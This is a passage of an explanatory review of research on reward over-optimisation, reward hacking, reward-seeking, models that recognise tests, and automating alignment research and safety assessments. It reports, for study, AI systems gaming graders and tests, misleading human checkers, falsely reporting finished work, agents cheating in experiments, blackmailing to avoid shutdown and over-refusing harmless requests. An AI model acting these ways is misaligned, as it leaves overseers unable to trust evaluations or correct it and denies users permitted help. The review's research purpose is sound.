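A health adviser may learn whether a patient recovered, but not whether the patient would have recovered without the advice. Researchers can find this out for a treatment with a large trial, but rarely for a single piece of advice. A funder never finds out what a rejected proposal would have achieved unless somebody else pays for it. No later event can settle how much pain a patient should accept to avoid a small risk, or how a funder should weigh novelty against the chance of success, because the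 answers depend on what people want.

The outcome of a safety judgement may come too late to be useful. Bowkis and colleagues describe an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI model is not scheming. Researchers produce one by combining many experiments, and may overestimate how far the results support each other if the experiments share a flawed assumption. An assessment that is too optimistic could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake. If the assessment is too pessimistic and the developer holds the model back, people may never find out that it was safe.

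## What happens when models are trained against a partial measure

Developers can't wait years to learn whether a piece of advice was right, so they train models against whatever measure they have now. Since 2020, researchers have trained models against one measure and checked the results with a better one to see how much damage the first measure's errors cause.

### Summaries that got worse as their scores rose

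In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize against their reward model for summaries of Reddit posts. They trained several models to write summaries that an early version of the reward model would score highly, allowing some to change more than others from the starting model. People compared each model's summaries with human-written ones.

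Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further gains, but people liked the summaries less and less. In the end its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

The researchers found a similar pattern with ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. When they picked the best of many summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model. ROUGE also became less useful as the models improved. It matched human judgments about 57% of the time for summaries from models trained without human feedback, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for summaries from a model trained with it. Nobody had trained that model to raise its ROUGE score, so a measure can stop working even if nobody optimises for it.

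To limit over-optimisation, the researchers penalised their final models for drifting too far from the starting model. With this penalty, training against the reward model worked well. After adjusting for length, people still preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time.

### A formula for over-optimisation

Tracing the whole curve with human ratings would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these labels to train smaller reward models as proxies, then optimised answers against the proxies.

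The simplest way to do this is *best-of-n* selection, in which a model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. They found that the true gain follows the formula

true gain = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the selected answers differ, as a group, from what the starting model would normally write. The constant α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence depends only on n:

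d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25.

| Distance d | Answers to choose from | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = 2. Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six, and choosing from 24 million is no better than picking an answer at random. The researchers proposed the formula after experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

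In reinforcement learning, the model changes to earn higher scores. Its true gain follows a similar curve, d(α − β log d), but rises and falls over much larger values of d. The gain peaked higher with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more comparisons. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. Penalising drift had much the same effect as stopping the training early and did not make the model better at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

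A developer would want to stop when the true gain peaks, but the proxy's score keeps rising past that point. Finding the peak requires another measure of quality, which the large reward model provided here at almost no cost. The proxies also learned from perfectly consistent labels, whereas people's ratings are noisy, so the exact curves may not hold for human judgement.

### When people check the results

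The people in the 2020 study could still tell when the summaries had got worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can also make a model better at fooling the people who check its work. One model answered questions about the QuALITY stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs.

For the questions, the researchers trained against two reward models, one based on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether the work came from before or after training.

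| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but they got better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read but often passed every test the students thought to write. When the researchers used the correct answers as the reward instead, accuracy rose and mistakes misled people far less often.

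The researchers also tried a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately given a habit of writing flawed programs. It did little better than guessing on their own model's flawed programs.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute the main result. They report major bugs in the code, which they say made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims, though they call this evidence partial. If they are right, the study shows how badly a model trained on an easily exploited reward can mislead people, but provides little evidence that ordinary training has this effect.

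### Training against rubrics

Developers can also train a model to raise its score on a rubric. This can go wrong if the judge gives undeserved credit or the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, grading its answers. Three leading models from different companies, whose verdicts were not used in training, then marked the answers with the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the majority of the three on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

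Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit but all three checkers rejected that credit. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The judges' agreement with the checkers before training therefore did little to predict how unreliable the weak judge would become.

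On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, that only implied the required point, or that were on the right topic but didn't make that point.

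The rubrics remained flawed even with a better judge. The same three checkers compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to answers from the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate and much less concise.

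About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. The model could therefore earn points by adding material without making sure it was true. The headache rubric similarly had no criterion for a safe dose.

Some of the preference for the untrained model may be bias, since recent AI judges tend to mark down padded answers. But the number of incorrect claims also rose during training, which is a real loss of quality. The researchers did only one training run for each combination of judge and subject, so some differences between runs may be due to chance.

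Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a stronger judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. That likelihood rises as the model learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four runs it peaked within 100 steps of the checkers' score. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, even in the runs where the checkers' score had started to fall. However, the likelihood only measures how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric leaves out.

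*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks over-optimisation through the gap between the training judge's score and a stronger judge's score. A constant bias in either judge cannot make this gap grow during training, so a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge, although the stronger judge can be wrong too.

Researchers can study the causes more directly by planting a known bias in the judge and watching how the model learns to exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for this and lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the exploits that earlier studies found.

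### Models that side with their grader

Besides learning to exploit one judge's weaknesses, a model can learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and delivering that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that shares their aims.

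To tell them apart, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to finish a coding task.

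The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Later versions also sided more with the grader over users or developers, on average across 14 coding tests. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the models' behaviour changed much less over the run. This suggests that the models had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and the results may not apply to models with safety training.

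In a separate experiment, changing what the ordinary gpt-oss-120b model believed about its grader shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average. For a version trained to cheat on tests, the average shift was 86 points.

Reward-seeking limits how much researchers can learn from a held-out measure. Researchers usually check whether a model has exploited one judge by having another judge grade its work. But a model that is good at guessing what graders reward may also satisfy the second judge, yet behave differently when it believes nobody is grading it.

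### Ten alignment failures and several benchmarks

Even so, training against partial measures has sometimes produced improvements that held up under other tests. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes AI agents that searched for ways to reduce ten common alignment failures.

For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model that had the problem. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents could not train on benchmark questions or on answers from a stronger model.

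The score combined three to five benchmarks that tested the same failure in different ways. For example, the jailbreak benchmarks disguised harmful requests with a strange string of text, a role-play or a change of wording. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

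A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. This measure resembles performance gap recovered, except that nobody has to train a second model to find the ceiling.

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 0.6, 0.5 and 0 of the gaps has an ordinary average of 0.37 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method cannot score well by doing very well on two benchmarks and ignoring the third.

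| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
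| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The researchers then checked whether the gains extended beyond these benchmarks. Each failure had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw, with new scenarios, a new subject or a new format. The held-out benchmark for prompt injection tested a model using software tools. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures.

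Anthropic's auditing tool Petri provided a more open-ended test because its scenarios were new and did not come from any benchmark. The agents' methods made the models safer for almost every type of failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals.

The audits are cleaner evidence than the held-out benchmark, because the researchers used the benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit and to try on larger models, but didn't select anything by audit score in these experiments.

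A separate check was meant to stop the agents from making a model safer by making it less capable. It covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and rejected a method only if a score fell by a statistically clear margin. Chen and colleagues concede that it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points, so it ruled out a collapse in ability but allowed smaller, still noticeable losses. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten of the best methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

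### How far the benchmarks could be trusted

To test whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues had one team of agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third, neither of which the agents had optimised. A chart in the paper shows that the method also closed 69.4% of the gap on the held-out benchmark, so it generalised to one new test. This experiment alone is therefore mixed evidence.

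The jailbreak results were clearer. Three teams each optimised a different benchmark. Each raised its own score, but the average change on the other tests was close to zero. Single benchmarks also rewarded models for refusing too much. On one of them, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for those that passed. The most extreme method produced a model that answered only 6% of harmless requests.

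Using several benchmarks helped, but higher benchmark scores did not always mean a safer model. For two of the failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri scores range from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method's place in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
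| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. The last large gains on the benchmarks made little difference to the audits, though results did not clearly decline at the top as they did in Gao and colleagues' curve. The benchmarks may have stopped being a useful guide to safety, or such small models may already have been about as safe as half an hour of training could make them. With only four methods for each failure, the researchers could not rule out that safety was still slowly improving.

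Choosing the best of about 150 methods also inflates the winning score, just as picking the best of nineteen models did on TASTE. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 8 points too high. This inflation does not affect the audits, since the researchers did not use them to pick the winner.

The study compared its agents with 28 researchers experienced in AI safety, who proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But the agents saw a score after every attempt, while the people could not test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can produce many promising methods for people to refine, not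 as a direct comparison.

Some agents tried to cheat, as others had in the April 2026 weak-to-strong experiment. The researchers identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

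### Automated audits as a measure of alignment

In a Petri audit, the auditing model invents a scenario from a short description of the behaviour to look for. An AI judge then scores the conversation by the worst behaviour in it. For a jailbreak, a clear refusal scores 1 and detailed help with the harmful request scores 8 to 10. The method covers many more situations than a fixed list of questions, but the result still depends on what the auditor tries and what the judge detects.

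In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike uses automated audits to argue that models became much better aligned during 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) scored much better on these audits than Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (May), and Opus 4.5 (November) scored better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.5. Leike adds that fixed tests and users' impressions also showed improvement, which makes it less likely that the gains were only an artefact of the audits.

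Anthropic also used the audits to guide its work on alignment, so they were not a fully held-out measure. Chen and colleagues had agents optimise audit scores directly. Twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The best version to pass every check closed roughly a fifth of the gap to a perfect audit score. Another version scored more than twice as high and was safer on nine of the ten behaviours, but it refused more harmless requests. The researchers had expected this shortcut and rejected any version that refused significantly more than the original model. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections.

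In a shorter experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on only about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had chosen its data using the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The result also covers only the ten failures in the audit, and the researchers warn against generalizing it to alignment as a whole.

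### Models that recognise a test

Audits are only informative if a model behaves in them as it would in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in ordinary use but never when it recognises an audit. If it recognises half of its audits, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be 5%. If further training teaches it to recognise 90% of them, the measured rate will fall to 1%, even though the model misbehaves just as often in ordinary use.

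Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised such tests. When a prompt stated what the grader preferred, one model called it a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Another chose what the users wanted because it expected graders to reward that. Both answers look well aligned, but the second model was still trying to please a grader. This is one reason the researchers taught models about the grader through training documents instead of prompts.

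According to Leike, Anthropic saw early signs that its models were recognising tests, and examined their internal workings to estimate how much this affected the results. For Opus 4.5, the company found and removed a set of training data that had made the model much more likely to recognise tests. The final model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less. If its good behaviour had mainly come from recognising tests, misbehaviour should have gone up. Leike's best guess is that test recognition had a small effect compared with the real progress, though he does not extend this to other companies' models.

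Chen and colleagues guarded against the problem by rejecting methods that made their larger models more aware of being tested. An AI judge rated this awareness from the audit conversations, so it could catch only suspicions that showed in what the model wrote. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about its grader without mentioning them.

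## Alignment research as a fuzzy task

Before a company releases a model, someone has to judge whether it is safe based on audits, benchmarks and experiments. Two experts can accept every test result and still reach different conclusions because they disagree about how much each result shows. There is no answer key to check these judgments against. AI companies want their models to take over more and more of alignment research, which would eventually include making this judgment about the next model.

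### From test results to a verdict

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next. Agent 1 and human researchers study Agent 2 and estimate how likely it is that Agent 2 is not scheming. If this overall safety assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 2, which then helps study Agent 3. People hand over a larger share of the research to the agents with each generation.

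The paper assumes that the first agent is not scheming, so no agent is sabotaging the work. It also sets aside the case in which researchers fail to align the next agent and know it. The remaining danger is a convincing but wrong assessment.

Researchers cannot safely measure the alignment of a very advanced system directly, so they study proxies, such as honesty tests, model organisms, signals from inside the model, and trials on weaker models.

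Somebody then has to judge how much each proxy shows about the system the company wants to release. Suppose an auditing tool finds a planted goal in a small model. Experts can only give an opinion on whether the tool would find a goal that arose naturally in a much larger model, and their opinions may all be wrong in the same direction.

Such errors do not cancel out when researchers collect more studies, because the studies share methods and assumptions, the agents that produce them share weights and training data, and the people who review them share biases.

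In most sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes. This works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where they are harder to test. In alignment, the correction may come only after a developer has released a misaligned system.

Human alignment research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to spot. One reason is that training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a typical paper contains 20 errors, of which reviewers would notice 15. If training removes 14 of those 15, a typical paper will have six errors, of which reviewers would notice one. The research is much better, but a review that finds no errors is now much weaker evidence that there are none.

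Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In the paper's example, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file scheming_test.py, which reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Models can sometimes identify who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they might also recognise a test from details a reviewer would never check. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to read, and some of it may rest on arguments that people cannot follow. If agents start to design the metrics as well, a flaw in one metric will affect all the work that optimises it.

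The paper cites the companies' own evaluations as evidence that current models already produce misleading work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The figures therefore support only part of the argument, that models may fake success when a task is too hard for them.

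### Ten studies with one shared assumption

The paper describes ten studies that each suggest the next agent is not scheming, and warns that they could be much weaker together than they look. It gives no numbers, but the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose researchers start with even odds that a model is safe, and each study's result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, the odds multiply:

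2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1 in favour of safety

The chance that the model is unsafe is then 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose all ten studies assume that the *persona selection model* is correct. On this view, a language model has learned to play many characters from the text it read, and further training selects one of them. If the view is wrong, the ten results show nothing and the odds stay even. Suppose that after seeing the results, the researchers still think there is a 20% chance that it is wrong. Then

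chance that the model is unsafe = 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1% ≈ 10%

This is about a hundred times the first figure, although none of the studies reported anything false. The table shows what happens with fewer or more studies if the 20% doubt remains.

| Studies that favour safety | Chance the model is unsafe, if the studies are independent | Chance the model is unsafe, if all share the doubtful assumption |
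|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 37% |
| 5 | 3% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 10% |

After ten studies, another ten of the same kind make almost no difference. An experiment that tested the assumption and reduced the doubt about it from 20% to 10% would halve the risk to 5%.

The calculation is only possible because the researchers know which assumption the studies share. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about connections that nobody has noticed, which can exist among a group of papers even if no two of them seem related. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records each result and whether they match. Any two of these three facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

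The connections can also change suddenly. Many studies may assume that a model cannot do *gradient hacking*, which means deliberately influencing how training changes it. If the next model learns to do this, all those studies fail at once.

Safety engineers and forecasters have similar problems, and the paper suggests borrowing their methods. One is the *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram of which pieces of evidence depend on which, with probabilities attached. Another option is to base the assessment on a few key papers, which simplifies the connections. But if an agent selects the papers, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Debate in its present form does not solve the problem, because it breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another.

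### Which research people can check

Some alignment research is much easier to check than this. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it.

In *number-go-up* research, a clear score shows whether the work succeeded. The standard example is training a model to predict internet text more accurately. Some alignment work is like this, such as trying to lower how often a model flatters users.

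No single score measures progress in *normal science*. Biologists and physicists also have to ask whether an experiment was worth doing and what its result means. But competing interpretations lead to different predictions, which further experiments can test, and some questions have a mathematical answer. Carlsmith counts most experimental work on alignment as normal science and thinks people have a good record of evaluating such research.

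In *conceptual research*, people can only think and argue, and nobody sees the answer afterwards. Carlsmith's examples outside AI are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. In alignment, they include describing how an AI system might become dangerous and planning an overall strategy. People have a weaker record here, with disagreements that last for generations. A question can move out of this category. For example, debate between AI systems was a conceptual proposal in 2018, and researchers have since tested it with human judges.

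Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an automated researcher as good as the top human experts without major conceptual advances. Many of these researchers could then run experiments on how to supervise models and how models behave where nobody can check them. The results would also help people evaluate conceptual work. Commercial incentives should help too, since companies need to evaluate fuzzy work to automate business strategy or cancer research. However, the solutions might come too late for alignment.

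However, Carlsmith also says that a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe, is partly conceptual work because it requires combining different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. So even if ordinary experiments supply all the evidence, the release decision still depends on conceptual judgement, where people have the weaker record.

People who evaluate a colleague's research also have evidence about the colleague, who is probably trying to get the right answer. They have less such evidence about an AI system, so they have to rely more on the work itself.

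Charlie Griffin's note *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds that some checks are unsafe to run. Making AI more capable or profitable also involves fuzzy tasks, but their effects eventually appear in something a company can safely measure. For example, a document on company culture may affect profits. More direct tests may carry greater financial and legal risks, but even an irresponsible company could probably run several and learn from them.

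Alignment research may have no safe test as informative as those available for capabilities research. Griffin concludes that automated alignment research could fail even if the alignment problem is solvable, because capabilities research might get better feedback and move faster. The success of automated alignment research therefore depends largely on whether researchers can find alignment tasks with feedback that is fairly direct and fairly safe to obtain.

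### Leike's case for automating the work anyway

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike agrees that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task and that nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence. Leike still thinks people can automate much of the research without first solving the problem of fuzzy tasks.

The first part of the case is that people can leave aligning a superintelligence to a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, provided they can trust it to do the work. If people could have worked out how to align a superintelligence, this model can too. Because its work would be at a human level and in a field they know well, alignment researchers could understand it.

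Leike also argues that much of the field already has usable metrics. Besides PGR and automated auditing, researchers can use automated attacks to measure progress on *control*, which aims to prevent harm even from a misaligned model. In other areas, they could write a rubric, let agents optimise against it, fix the flaws the agents exploit, and repeat until the rubric is hard to cheat.

Anthropic's experience in 2025 supported this optimism. Simple changes to training often worked very well. For example, it wrote training data to stop what it calls agentic misalignment, such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, and the behaviour has been close to zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over the same year, Claude came to write nearly all the research code and do most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to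 keep their AI tools.

*Research taste*, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, is the hardest part of alignment research to automate. Leike says decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of the time. Claude had been passing the alignment team's interview on generating research ideas since version 3.7, though even the best model on TASTE later fell well short of human agreement. If models lack taste, developers could collect examples of good taste for training. They could also let agents try many ideas, including dull ones, then keep the most interesting results and have agents replicate them many times. Even if none of this worked, people would get much more done with the engineering automated.

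The August 2026 experiment on ten alignment failures fits this picture well, since agents made real progress by trying many methods. But time spent is a poor guide to how much a decision matters. A surgeon may spend ten minutes deciding whether to operate and four hours operating, and the decision can still matter more. Replication also has a limit, since it exposes results that were due to chance but repeats any false assumption the experiment rests on.

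Leike reports that Anthropic's scalable oversight research focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. The team does not know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for do not benefit from reasoning. Debate and similar methods mostly give a judge more reasoning to consider, so they would not help on a task where people simply see the answer or don't.

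If this is right, the failure reflects the available tasks more than the methods, and results might differ on safety assessments because they clearly involve long chains of reasoning. TASTE may be a better test, since Claude Fable 5 did better on it with more reasoning, although the sample was small. But this explanation is a guess, and it may also be that the methods do not work on fuzzy tasks.

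Leike also acknowledges that people will not always be able to read models' work. Once people no longer understand what models do on many tasks, improving the models will be like raising the score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

### Pfau's objections and Leike's replies

Jacob Pfau, who later wrote the May 2026 paper with Bowkis, replied in the comments on Leike's post. Pfau was also optimistic that AI would speed up alignment research, but thought the post overlooked the structural risk that models might all make the same subtle errors and nobody would be able to detect them. Pfau considered this more important than whether models have enough taste on an average task.

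Pfau argued that science is trustworthy mainly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and less because of individual scientists' judgement. The field would lose this protection if one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research. Leike shared this concern, but expected a period in which people would still check the important results and could change the models' instructions when they found a recurring error. This should work for errors that people notice, but not for those on hard-to-supervise tasks, which reviewers miss because they share the mistake or do not know what to look for.

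Pfau next argued that nobody can separate the fuzzy judgements from the rest of the work and check them. An agent that writes a program for an experiment decides how to organise the code, what to plot and which patterns to mention, and people cannot practically check every such choice. Leike replied that most of these choices hardly matter. Researchers could test this by having several agents analyse the same data and seeing how often their choices change the conclusion. Leike also called improving performance on fuzzy tasks one of the biggest weak points in the plan and wished that more people worked on it.

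Pfau also expected models' judgement to become less reliable as they surpassed people. Models can now learn what a clear plot or a good explanation of a proof looks like from large amounts of human writing. No such writing exists for work beyond human ability, so training has to rely more on people's preferences, which are a weaker guide. Leike answered that developers can reach human level by collecting examples from alignment researchers, and that going further is a problem for the automated researcher to solve.

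Experts disagree about which alignment research is good. Carlsmith asks who would decide what counts as research at the level of a top human expert. A model trained on one group's examples would probably learn that group's mistakes too.

In a later comment, Pfau worried that models might become too good in ways that nobody can explain. Senior scientists develop instincts about what will be productive, and they find these instincts hard to put into words. A model that does many papers' worth of work in a week could develop much stronger instincts. People would then have to let the model steer the research by instincts they don't understand, or insist on explanations and lose much of the speed.

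### Practising on questions with known answers

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for judgements that people cannot reliably check. One is to improve the feedback with scalable oversight. The other is to train on a related task that people can check and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it could then design a good experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will only learn to predict the results of bad tests.

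To find out whether either approach works, researchers need tasks that resemble safety assessments but have known answers. The paper suggests tasks that only experts can judge, as in sandwiching, and finished research that a model has not seen. It also proposes testing agents on sets of related forecasts, such as the chance that three companies will all miss their targets in the same year. This would directly test whether agents can combine evidence that is not independent, because the outcomes eventually become known.

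Another proposal extends the planted bug to a collection of papers. One team has an agent hide errors in the papers, and another team tries to find the errors with AI help. This would produce a list of the kinds of error that get past each type of review.

Agents might also help by condensing a large body of research into a few new studies that people could read. The score would be how well a second agent could predict the original research's conclusions from the new studies alone. This would provide a number to optimise, and having fewer studies would make shared assumptions easier to spot. However, a perfect score would only mean that the new studies reproduced the old conclusions, including any that were wrong.

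### How METR judged Anthropic's evidence

Companies already have to reach such verdicts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, as one step in its case on misalignment, that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour in general. Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the training these particular models received, and tests of the models themselves. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on two of these lines taken individually, and only "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two.

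As with the ten studies, the strength of the combined conclusion depends on whether the four lines of evidence could fail together. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This would weaken the evidence from tests of the current models, and probably also from experience with earlier models, which Anthropic judged partly by similar tests.

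In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they had a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than they would have had from the public evidence alone.

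A conclusion that the risk is low because the models are weak no longer applies once a stronger model arrives. If the same conclusion had rested on evidence that the alignment training worked, people might have learned something about the next model too.

The agreement is also weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find gaps in its reasoning but were unlikely to find evidence missing from it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

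METR had questioned Anthropic's evidence before. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR did not think the company's report adequately supported this conclusion, as it explained in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how likely the company's alignment tests were to detect a problem if the model could recognise the tests.

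For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. But much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outside experts cannot repeat the judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

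METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, drew on this access. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

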